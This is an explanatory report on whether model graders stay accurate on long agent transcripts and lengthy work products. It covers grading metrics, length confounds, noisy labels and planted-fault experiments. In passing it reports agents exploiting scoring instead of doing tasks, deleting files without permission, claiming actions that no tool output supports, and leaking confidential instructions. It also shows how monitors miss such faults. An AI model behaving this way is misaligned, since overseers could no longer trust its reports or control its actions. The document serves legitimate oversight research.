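# How reliable model graders are on long agent transcripts and lengthy work products

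## What model graders do, and how long their material has become

A model grader is a language model that scores, compares or checks another AI system's work. Research papers mostly call it an "LLM judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use graders because AI systems now write more than people can read, and because older automatic measures miss much of what matters in open-ended text. BLEU, for instance, counts the word sequences an output shares with a reference text, so a good answer in different words can score badly.

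Much of the early testing of graders used chat answers of a paragraph or two. Graders now also read transcripts of software agents that took hundreds of steps, research reports as long as a journal article, and whole code repositories. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this change has exposed the limits of graders that read an item once and give a verdict without checking anything themselves.

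### What a grader receives and returns

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a grader's input into two parts, the instruction and the content. The instruction contains the original task and the required form of the verdict, sometimes with aids such as a list of requirements or an expert's answer. The content is the work to be graded. The grader returns a verdict, often with a written explanation.

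The graded content may be a trajectory or a work product. A trajectory (or transcript) is the ordered record of an agent's run: its messages, the tools it called, what those tools returned, and its final answer. The work product is what the agent hands over at the end. If a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, the work product is the patch, and the trajectory includes every file the agent opened and every test it ran. A grader may need both, since an agent can produce a working patch but also delete files without permission during the run.

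A pointwise grader scores one item by itself, a pairwise grader chooses the better of two, and a listwise grader ranks several. Graders that compare items can favour an item because of its position, so Chen and colleagues run each pair in both orders and average the results.

Verdicts can also be holistic, with a single judgement on the whole item, or fine-grained, with separate judgements on steps, passages or requirements. A rubric is a list of requirements for a piece of work, each called a criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example based on a real case. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a configuration file. The assistant refuses, but in doing so discloses a confidential rule from its own instructions. The criterion asks whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing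 those instructions. The grader wrongly answers yes because the assistant protected the key.

The "correct answer" in such a test is the reference label, the verdict that researchers take as true when they check a grader. It may come from experts, from a program that runs the code, or from a fault that researchers planted. A reference label differs from a reference answer, which is a sample solution that the grader may consult while grading. The source of the labels affects what a test can show. Chen and colleagues criticise another recent test set, Long-form RewardBench, because a model-grader pipeline produced most of its labels, so a grader can score well by sharing the pipeline's biases.

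### What the verdicts are for

The most familiar use of model graders is scoring benchmarks. An organisation runs several models on the same tasks, has a grader mark the results, and ranks the models by average score. Developers also use graders to filter training data, keeping only the examples that pass. When an agent has attempted a task several times, a grader can pick which attempt to hand over.

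Graders can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, the grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. This also reinforces behaviour that the grader wrongly approved.

Model graders are also used to monitor agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, runs each agent six times on each of its tasks, about 1,000 runs in all. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models and keyword searches help staff flag runs in which the agent may have exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs. An unflagged run keeps its score, so the models' misses matter even with human review.

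### How to score a grader

Suppose a team has 100 agent runs with reference labels. The agent completed the task in 80 runs and failed in 20. A grader reads each run and marks it pass or fail.

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run truly passes | 76 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 80 |
| Run truly fails | 10 (false positives, FP) | 10 (true negatives, TN) | 20 |
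| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 86 / 100 = 86%.
- Precision is the share of the grader's passes that the runs deserved: TP / (TP + FP) = 76 / 86 = 88%.
- Recall is the share of truly passing runs that the grader passes: TP / (TP + FN) = 76 / 80 = 95%.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of truly failed runs that the grader passes: FP / (FP + TN) = 10 / 20 = 50%.
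- Balanced accuracy is the mean of the grader's accuracy on true passes and its accuracy on true failures: ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] = ½ × (95% + 50%) = 72.5%.

This grader misses half of the failures even though its accuracy is 86%. A grader that passed every run would reach 80% accuracy and 100% recall, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Peng and colleagues therefore rank graders by balanced accuracy, which they calculate for each category of criterion and then average across the categories.

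Precision and recall also depend on which verdict counts as positive. If the grader's job is to catch failures, "fail" becomes the positive verdict, and the same table gives a recall of 10 / 20 = 50% and a precision of 10 / 14 = 71%.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader's verdicts and the labels were independent but kept their overall pass rates. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In the example, pₒ is 0.86. The grader passes 86% of runs, and 80% are labeled as passes, so pₑ = (0.86 × 0.80) + (0.14 × 0.20) = 0.716. Kappa is therefore 0.144 / 0.284, or about 0.51.

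Kappa can also measure how consistently people labelled the data. Two groups of annotators independently labelled all of Peng and colleagues' data and agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.808. Those two numbers imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the high raw agreement did not come from a lopsided mix of passes and failures. The annotators initially disagreed on nearly one criterion in ten, and settled those cases by going back to the evidence.

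Chen and colleagues measure pairwise accuracy as the share of pairs in which the grader's preference matches the experts', converting scores and rankings into preferences where necessary. A tie counts as correct only if the experts also recorded a tie. Because each pair has three possible outcomes, guessing would not be expected to score 50%.

### The mismatch in length

Much of the evidence that graders agree with people comes from short texts. Chen and colleagues measured the items in seven established test sets for graders and found mean lengths between 94 and 446 tokens. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so the longest mean is about 330 words. The medians are lower, from 49 to 387 tokens. The table compares those seven test sets with Chen and colleagues' own, LongJudgeBench, and Peng and colleagues' RuVerBench.

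| Test set | What the grader has to judge | Instances | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | Preferences that shift with context | 11,167 | 94 |
| LLMBar | Instruction-following, with misleading wrong answers | 419 | 106 |
| PreferenceBench | Pairs of answers against stated criteria | 1,998 | 177 |
| MT-Bench | Multi-turn question answering | 4,796 | 194 |
| RewardBench | Preferred against rejected answers | 8,108 | 195 |
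| RewardBench 2 | Preferred against rejected answers | 1,865 | 312 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 620 | 446 |
| RuVerBench, research part | One criterion against a research report | 1,615 | 7,100 |
| LongJudgeBench | Reports, surveys, reviews, fiction and long reasoning | 1,944 | 9,250 |
| RuVerBench, coding part | One criterion against a coding agent's trajectory | 843 | 49,400 |

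The average item in LongJudgeBench is about 20 times as long as the average item in JudgeBench, and the average coding trajectory in RuVerBench is about 110 times as long. Lengths also vary widely within LongJudgeBench, where analyses of reasoning average about 3,050 tokens and scientific surveys about 28,760.

These figures are for single outputs, but a grader that compares outputs has to read more than one. The survey portion of LongJudgeBench has 164 surveys on 41 topics, or four per topic. A grader that ranks all four surveys on a topic in a single prompt would have to read about 115,000 tokens.

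### Agents are completing longer tasks

The material will probably keep growing, because agents are taking on bigger jobs. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human expert time, at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task in its collection, then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures to find that length.

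In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum summary of METR's revised method, gives a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models.

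METR's task collection has had trouble keeping up with improving models. Since May 2026, its tracker has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. One of the judgement tasks was to grade philosophical arguments, and models did worse at it than people.

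The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure, and notes that the collection has few very long tasks and that human times for these are more often guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty.

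Models perform worse on real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, compares METR's results with AI companies' internal records. It finds that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and nine minutes at Google. On METR's tasks, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours. Agents at OpenAI are still improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update from the same month estimates that their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

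METR cautions that its time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long an agent runs or how much text it produces. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions, so a doubled horizon doesn't necessarily mean a transcript twice as long. METR also designs its tracker's tasks so that a program can check the results. Model graders are most useful for work that a program can't check, the messier kind on which METR found that agents do worse.

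### Three meanings of "length"

A coding trajectory of 49,000 tokens is longer than a chat answer in at least three ways.

One aspect of length is the number of tokens the grader has to read. An agent that prints a large log file can add 30,000 tokens to its trajectory in a single step, and most of that text may have no bearing on the verdict. The grader's main difficulty is then finding the relevant parts.

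Length can also mean the number of steps a grader has to follow. In a run of 60 actions, whether action 40 was sensible may depend on what the agent learned at action 12 and undid at action 30. A 40-line proof can have steps that depend on each other in this way in under 1,000 tokens, while a long survey article may have no sequence of actions to follow.

The grader must also combine pieces of evidence that can be far apart. Peng and colleagues point out that a criterion about tool use may require checking every relevant tool call in a trajectory, and one about citation format may require checking citations in several sections. Some criteria require comparing passages that can each look fine alone, such as when a report's summary gives one figure and its appendix gives another.

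METR draws a related distinction for tasks. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Debugging a complex system is different, since each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Grading is similar. A team can split 200 independent citation checks into 200 short jobs, but splitting up an agent's run loses the links between early and late steps.

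The three kinds of length tend to increase together. The coding trajectories in RuVerBench have more tokens than its research reports, and they also contain failed attempts, backtracking and repairs. Peng and colleagues found that grading was less accurate on the coding trajectories, but that comparison alone cannot show which kind of length was responsible, or whether coding criteria are harder to grade.

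### Losing accuracy and liking length

Graders can also favour long answers. You et al. list a preference for verbosity among the known biases of single-pass graders, and Chen et al. name length bias as a recurring problem. A grader can have this bias without losing accuracy on long items, and vice versa.

A grader's bias toward longer answers is a separate problem from losing accuracy as the material gets longer. A grader that always picks the longer of two answers will be right on 50% of pairs, whether they run to 200 tokens or 20,000, if the longer answer is better exactly half the time at each length. A grader that judges short pairs well but picks at random once the items pass 20,000 tokens has no preference for length, but its accuracy falls to chance on the long pairs.

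In pointwise grading, a bias toward longer items can leave a grader's balanced accuracy unchanged. Suppose a grader passes 80% of good work and fails 80% of bad work when items are short, but passes 90% of good work and fails 70% of bad work when they are long. Balanced accuracy is 80% in both cases, but the false acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30%, so a team using the grader to catch faulty runs would miss more of them on long items.

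The question is whether graders are less accurate on longer items when the kind of fault, its difficulty and the quality of the reference labels stay the same. Answering it requires identifying which of the three kinds of length changed and reporting errors on good and bad work separately. Each grading job also needs its own answer: judging a whole run, finding the step that went wrong, scoring a report, checking one criterion, and investigating with tools.

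## Measuring whether accuracy falls with length

### Accuracy by length bin

To test whether length affects accuracy, researchers usually sort items with reference labels into bins by length and compute the grader's accuracy in each bin. If accuracy is lower in the longest bin than in the shortest, the grader appears to do worse on long material.

The choice of bins can affect the result. Chen and colleagues measure the length of a pair as the average of its two outputs, so a pair with outputs of 2,000 and 18,000 tokens falls in the same bin as a pair with two outputs of 10,000. A grader biased toward long answers may treat those pairs very differently. Chen and colleagues also set bin boundaries separately for each dataset, because fixed boundaries would leave some bins almost empty. An item binned as long in one dataset may therefore be shorter than an item binned as short in another.

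Accuracy estimates from small bins are noisy. If a grader is right on 80% of the 50 items in a bin, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such bins is about 16 points, so a 10-point drop could easily be due to chance.

Published results differ on how accuracy changes with length. Chen and colleagues plotted accuracy against length on six datasets and concluded that the relationship depends on the dataset. On DR-Bench, all four graders were more accurate on fairly short items than on the shortest or longest ones. On other datasets, graders were sometimes more accurate on longer items.

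*DeFA* (2026) introduces a method for finding the step where an agent's run went wrong. On a set of failed runs called Who&When, the method's accuracy at naming the exact step fell from 45.8% on runs with 11 to 32 steps to 17.2% on runs with 33 to 130 steps. Longer runs also have more steps to choose from, so a random guess would be right at most 3% of the time in the longer group, compared with at least 3% in the shorter one.

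### When longer runs fail more often

An agent's longer runs are often the ones that fail. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, success rates fell as the number of actions grew, especially steeply once a run passed the typical length of a successful one.

Measured accuracy can fall with length even if length doesn't affect the grader, because the share of runs that truly succeed may differ between short and long runs. If a grader is right on 90% of true successes and 70% of true failures at every length, its accuracy is 0.90p + 0.70(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that truly succeed. If half the short runs succeed but only a tenth of the long runs do, accuracy falls from 80% (0.45 + 0.35) to 72% (0.09 + 0.63).

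A stricter grader would produce the opposite curve. If it were right on 70% of successes and 90% of failures, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 88% over the same two bins.

Balanced accuracy removes this problem, since it is 80% in both bins for either grader. But it becomes unstable when successes or failures are rare. In a bin of 50 long runs with five successes, changing the verdict on one success moves balanced accuracy by 10 points.

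Precision, however, depends on how often the agents fail. In the short bin, 75% of the lenient grader's passes are correct. In the long bin only 25% are, because the grader correctly passes 9% of runs there and wrongly passes 27%. A team that relies on these passes would see a real loss of quality, but only because the agents fail more often.

### When longer items are harder

Even when the mix of successes and failures is constant, long items can be harder to grade than short ones for reasons other than length. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Scores were highest on short stock and industry research reports (58% and 60%) and lowest on bond prospectuses (about 10%), which were among the longest documents. But prospectuses also differ from research reports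 in vocabulary, structure and legal content. Regulatory documents were an exception to the pattern of lower scores on longer documents, with a score of 50%, perhaps because the models' training data included similar regulations.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, point out that in natural agent runs, length changes together with task difficulty and the type and position of the error. A short run may fail because of one wrong command, while a long run may fail because the agent misunderstood the request and based all its later work on that mistake.

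Comparing several runs of the same task helps, since the request and its requirements stay the same. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because whatever made one run longer may also change how hard it is to grade. The agent may have got stuck in the long run, and its failure could be subtler or more obvious than the failure in the short run. If an agent repeats the same broken command 80 times, the transcript is long but easy for the grader to mark as a failure.

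### When the labels get worse

People also make mistakes on long material, and a grader that is right where the label is wrong gets marked as wrong.

For pass/fail verdicts, the size of this effect is easy to work out. Let a be the probability that the grader is right, and h the probability that the label is right. The two agree when both are right or when both are wrong, since with only two possible verdicts they must then have made the same mistake. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability a·h and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − h), so:

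agreement = a·h + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Suppose the grader is right 95% of the time at every length. If the labels on short items are 90% accurate, measured agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. If the labels on long items are only 80% accurate, agreement falls to 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. The nine-point drop comes entirely from the less accurate labels. Even a perfect grader would agree with only 80% of the labels on the long items.

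A researcher who knows the label accuracy h can recover the grader's accuracy with a = (agreement + h − 1) / (2h − 1), provided h is above one half. For the long items, where h = 0.80, this gives 0.57 / 0.60 = 0.95. If the researcher instead assumes that labels on the long items are as accurate as those on the short ones, with h = 0.90, the estimate is only 0.84.

One way to estimate h is to have two people label the same items separately. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, they agree with probability h² + (1 − h)². By this formula, the 90.4% agreement between RuVerBench's two annotation groups would mean each group was about 95% accurate. To correct a length curve, a researcher would need to estimate h separately for each length bin.

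Correlated errors change the agreement rate. If c is the share of items on which the grader and the label are both wrong, agreement is a + h − 1 + 2c. With independent errors, c is (1 − a)(1 − h), which gives the earlier formula. When the grader and the label tend to be wrong on the same items, c is larger and agreement overstates the grader's accuracy.

Errors shared by the grader and the labels can hide a real decline in accuracy. If the grader's accuracy falls to 85% on long items and the labels' accuracy falls to 80%, the two would agree on 71% of those items if their errors were independent. But if both are wrong on the same 10.5% of items, they agree on 86%, the same as on the short items. Shared errors are plausible in long transcripts. An agent's confident closing summary can mislead both a human annotator and a model, and both may overlook a line in the middle of a log. If another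 model wrote the labels, the grader may also tend to make the same errors as that model.

Noisy labels also weaken balanced accuracy's protection against changes in the success rate. The earlier example was a grader that is right on 90% of successes and 70% of failures. If 10% of labels are wrong at every length, its measured balanced accuracy is 74% where half the runs succeed and about 65% where only a tenth do, although neither the grader nor the labels got worse. At the lower success rate, half of the runs labelled as successes are mislabelled failures, and the grader is marked wrong for rejecting them.

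*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares its own analysis of failed runs with the Who&When labels, in which people marked the decisive step. That step often comes after the agent first wrote the wrong belief into a plan or list of facts. A grader that named the origin of the problem would be scored as wrong, so some of these labels are questionable too. In a long run, more steps can separate a mistake from its visible effect, so this kind of disagreement may grow with length.

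### Where labels come from

Expert annotators can judge things that no program can check, such as whether an argument is sound or whether an agent took an unreasonable risk. They can also label failures that occur naturally in agents' work. But their time is expensive, and their accuracy may fall with length, just as the grader's may. Some kinds of natural failure can also be rare. For *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), people read transcripts to find runs in which an agent could reach the test's answers. They found very few in most of the development benchmarks, so the researchers added artificial examples.

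A programmatic state check compares the result of a run with the required result, for example by running tests on a patch or inspecting a database after the agent finishes. Because it doesn't read the transcript, its labels can be equally accurate at any transcript length, but they cover only the outcomes it was written to check.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support agent that refunds the correct amount without first checking eligibility. The database ends in the right state, so a state check passes the run. Mohammadi also wrote a checker with eight rules about the agent's steps, which caught every instance of four types of fault and none of two others. An added rule requiring calls to follow a fixed order caught every instance of one of the missed types. But when a model drove the agent, that rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules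 had passed, mostly because the agent escalated a case more than once.

Researchers can plant faults by deliberately damaging correct work. They then know what is wrong and where, and they still have the undamaged version for comparison. If the original is correct and the edit makes it worse, the labels are accurate however long the work is. The method can show whether a grader can catch a given fault, but not how often agents make that fault, because the researchers choose which faults to plant and how often.

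Planted faults may also leave unintended clues. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models could tell when a reply contained another customer's data instead of the user's own. The test needed pairs of values that looked equally plausible, and two leading models approved all 40 sets of examples. But a simple statistical test later showed that the wrong value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a grader could beat chance by distrusting large values. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings.

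Scoring can also reintroduce model judgement. *FLAWS* (2025) tests whether models can find errors planted in scientific papers. It measures how closely the wording of a reported passage matches the planted error, but it also uses the model that inserted the errors to judge whether the two correspond.

### Comparing a faulty run with its clean original

In a test with planted faults, a grader can raise its recall, the share of faulty runs it flags, by flagging more runs overall. Paired discrimination corrects for this by subtracting from recall the share of the faulty runs' clean originals that the grader flags. If every fault has its own original, balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ × paired discrimination, so a paired discrimination of zero means the grader does no better than chance.

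*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a similar measure outside agent runs, for models that check whether cited clauses are still in force. That measure subtracts false alarms on matched correct answers from faults caught for the right reason.

Mohammadi's experiment shows how much difference the correction makes. A scripted agent handles refund requests in six steps: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. To create faulty runs, a program changes one step and replays the tool calls in the simulated environment so that their outputs fit the change. The dataset has 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, and 100 clean runs.

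Four types of fault leave the reply to the customer unchanged. Mohammadi gave the runs to Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, in two set-ups. In one, the model read only the customer's request and the final reply, and judged whether the case was resolved. In the other, it read the whole run and was told to check each step against the written procedure.

| Planted fault | Flagged, reply only | Paired discrimination, reply only | Flagged, step by step | Paired discrimination, step by step |
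|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Asks for the policy of an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

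(The paired figures cover the 251 faults whose clean originals were among the 100 clean runs.)

For the first four faults, the reply-only grader received the same text as for the clean original, so it could not detect them. Its recall still ranged from 34% to 76%, which reflects how often it flagged clean runs of the same kind. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer orders. The two types of refund fault had the highest recall because they occur only in refund cases, where the grader often flagged clean runs too.

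Mohammadi later repeated the reply-only test with a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on these four types fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero. Recall alone would have suggested a large drop in the grader's ability to detect these faults, even though they weren't visible to it in either test.

The step-by-step grader flagged every fault of these four types and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct.

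The improvement came partly from seeing the steps and partly from the instruction to check them. When the model read the whole run but judged only the reply, its paired discrimination on the four types was +0.69. When it was told to check each step but saw only the reply, its discrimination stayed at about zero.

The step-by-step grader was poor at checking the reply itself. One invented promise, a voucher offered as an apology, appeared in eight runs, and the grader caught it every time. Three other invented promises appeared in 42 runs, and it caught one. In one of the runs it missed, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that no tool output mentioned. The grader went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

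A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, got the same step-by-step instruction. Its recall was 99%, but it flagged all 100 clean runs too.

Planted faults were also easier to catch than real ones. Of the 60 episodes in which Qwen drove the agent, Mohammadi's rules or outcome check marked 13 as failures, all early stops. The step-by-step grader flagged six of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The seven it missed had replies that read as if the agent had resolved the case, and none of the planted early stops had replies like that.

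The experiment can't show what happens on long runs, because its own runs are short and simple. The step-by-step prompts average about 1,000 tokens, including the instructions, which is about a fiftieth of the average coding trajectory in RuVerBench. All the clean runs follow one script with a single branch, and each faulty run has one fault. However, the experiment's paired design would work at any length.

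### Padding a run without improving it

A researcher can also make the work longer without changing its quality. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) does this to test whether graders prefer longer material. The software adds repeated sentences to the end of a good answer, then has a grader compare the original with the padded copy in both orders. The grader should prefer the original because the copy contains nothing new.

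KC tested a compressed version of Qwen 2.5 7B in four languages, with 40 of these comparisons in each. The model picked the padded copy 7.5% of the time in English, 17.5% in both Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. The English and Hindi rates represent three and ten comparisons, and each language had only ten original answers. The padding was also very light, since by KC's formula both strengths add a single sentence.

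*BabelJudge* has a matching test for agents, which adds needlessly repeated steps to the end of a good trajectory. It also defines eight other changes, such as swapping a tool, corrupting an argument or cutting the run off halfway. The paper describes the tests and the formulas for scoring them, but reports no results for trajectories.

Even if the padding test had results, it would measure only a preference for length. To measure a loss of accuracy, a researcher would need to pad the good run and the faulty run equally.

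### Changing only the surrounding material

A test that isolates length would start with one task, a clean run of it, and a copy of that run with a planted fault. The researcher would add the same extra material around both versions, in increasing amounts, and record how often the grader flags each. The mix of good and bad runs, the difficulty of the task, the type of fault and the quality of the labels would all stay fixed. The fault's position would also have to stay fixed, or vary separately from length. If the grader got worse at telling the two versions apart as material was added, none of the confounds above could explain the decline.

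Choosing the extra material is difficult because even filler with no distracting content can lower a model's performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. It also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the models could attend only to the relevant text.

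*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes the use of masking as a test of length. A model retrieved the right information 96% to 99% of the time with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler left visible, but only 48% to 54% of the time with the same filler masked. Masking leaves long gaps between positions in the text, and such gaps don't occur in training, so they may cause the drop in accuracy. Visible filler can also lower accuracy, as 4,096 tokens of blank space did on a general knowledge test, though 2,048 tokens did not.

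The content of the extra text also affects graders. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a plausible but wrong document, equal in length to the right one, raised a grader's false positives on error-free answers by more than two-thirds. Filler for an agent's run should therefore be relevant enough to look natural, without contradicting the run or adding new faults.

Several studies have varied length while applying some of these controls. An early example, *Bug In the Code Stack* (2024), assembles Python programs of different sizes from small blocks of code, plants a syntax error and asks a model for the error's line number and type.

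In a closer test of grading, Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each answer, inserting a factual error or a harmful phrase in one and a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place in the other. The inserted passage determines which copy is better, so these labels avoid Chen and colleagues' objection to the model-made labels in the main dataset.

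GPT-4o generally chose the correct copy less often as the answers grew longer. It also did worse when the error was in the middle than when it was near the beginning or end. A smaller model trained to output a numerical score was less sensitive to length, but did better when the error came late.

The test varies more than length. Gemini wrote new text for each length, and GPT-4o wrote each factual error to fit the text around it, so the errors changed as well. Huang and colleagues also say that they inserted one error per 1,000 tokens. It is unclear whether long answers contained several errors or appeared in several pairs with one error each. If they contained several, GPT-4o became less accurate despite having more chances to spot a difference, so the test understates the decline.

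*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) comes closer to the ideal design for agent runs. In its 311 failed trajectories, the fields for the agent's reasoning are empty after the annotated error. The researchers filled those fields with task-related text and left the error where it was. Accuracy at naming the faulty step fell by 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 (95% interval: 0 to 8.4) and by 9.0 points for Claude Sonnet 5. Another model wrote the added reasoning from the task and the earlier steps, so the decline could come from the extra length or from the content of the added text.

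Xu's experiment varied the number of turns from 2 to 64 and chose the filler turns independently of whether the run contained a leak. The models had a second run for comparison and a rule for comparing the two. A program checked the filler and found two passages that accidentally contained possible answers. Only two of the seven models got worse as the runs grew longer, losing up to 39 points of balanced accuracy, while the others stayed level or improved. Average accuracy across the models declined smoothly, although no individual model followed that pattern.

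Han and colleagues kept the fault fixed and varied how many planned actions a model reviewed at once. When models reviewed more actions, they caught more faults, but their rejections of clean plans rose even more, so they became worse at telling faulty plans from clean ones. Much of that loss came from missing information, because models in the longer reviews also didn't see the results of earlier actions.

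These experiments use short answers, scripted conversations or only a few steps. Extending them to real agent transcripts would require separate tests that vary the number of tokens, the number of dependent steps and the distance between pieces of evidence.

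## Judging a whole agent transcript at once

The simplest way to grade an agent is to put the task and the transcript of its run into one prompt and ask a model whether the agent passed or failed. In pairwise grading, the model instead picks the better of two runs.

### What fits in the prompt

Developers often shorten a transcript before a model grades it. This is typical for web agents, because describing every page an agent visits can take thousands of tokens. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared three grader designs. Agent Eval Refine gives the grader all of the agent's thoughts and actions but only the final page, as a screenshot or as a caption written by another model. NNetNav has a model describe what changed from each page to the next, then grades those descriptions. Lù and colleagues' own design gives the grader the thoughts and actions with either a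 final screenshot or the final accessibility tree, a text outline of the elements on a page.

Shortening a transcript can remove the evidence a verdict depends on. If the software cuts the part of a run that contains the fault, the grader can't detect it, just as Mohammadi's reply-only grader could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. Summarizing carries a similar risk, because the model that writes the summary may leave out the detail that matters.

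Sending the full record avoids this problem, but the record can exceed the grader's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in. Prompts close to the limit can also cause grading to fail. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) excluded about 3% of its grader calls because they still gave no usable verdict after two retries. These failures were concentrated in the longest outputs of two agents, where some graders were near their limits and returned truncated or malformed answers. Leaving such cases out can make graders look better on long material than they are.

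Pairwise grading gives the grader more to read. Comparing two average coding trajectories from RuVerBench takes about 99,000 input tokens, or about 198,000 if the grader compares them in both orders.

A grader can also overlook evidence that fits in the prompt, especially in the middle, as Huang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Agent transcripts contain the agent's own account of how the run is going, and if the agent writes that a step worked, the grader may take that as proof.

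### Web runs with expert labels

Lù and colleagues tested graders on 1,302 runs by four agents. The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from online shopping to updating schedules on a workplace IT platform. Six experts in web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and recorded whether each run succeeded, whether it had side effects, and whether the agent got stuck repeating itself. A second expert also labelled one agent's runs on one benchmark, and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time.

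None of the 12 graders reached 70% precision. The best was GPT-4o reading the final accessibility tree. Its precision was 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures, and its recall was 83.1%. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. The rules often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The rule required the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence containing the right name.

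Precision depends on the agents' success rates as well as the grader's accuracy, so the grader's error rates are more informative. For three of the benchmarks, the published success rates and precision figures are enough to work out how many successful and failed runs GPT-4o and the rules each marked as successful.

| Benchmark | Runs that truly succeeded | Successes GPT-4o passed | Failures GPT-4o passed | Successes the rules passed | Failures the rules passed |
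|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 38% | 89% | 24% | 54% | 9% |
| VisualWebArena | 29% | 86% | 20% | 58% | 4% |
| WorkArena++ | 15% | 56% | 6% | 38% | 1% |

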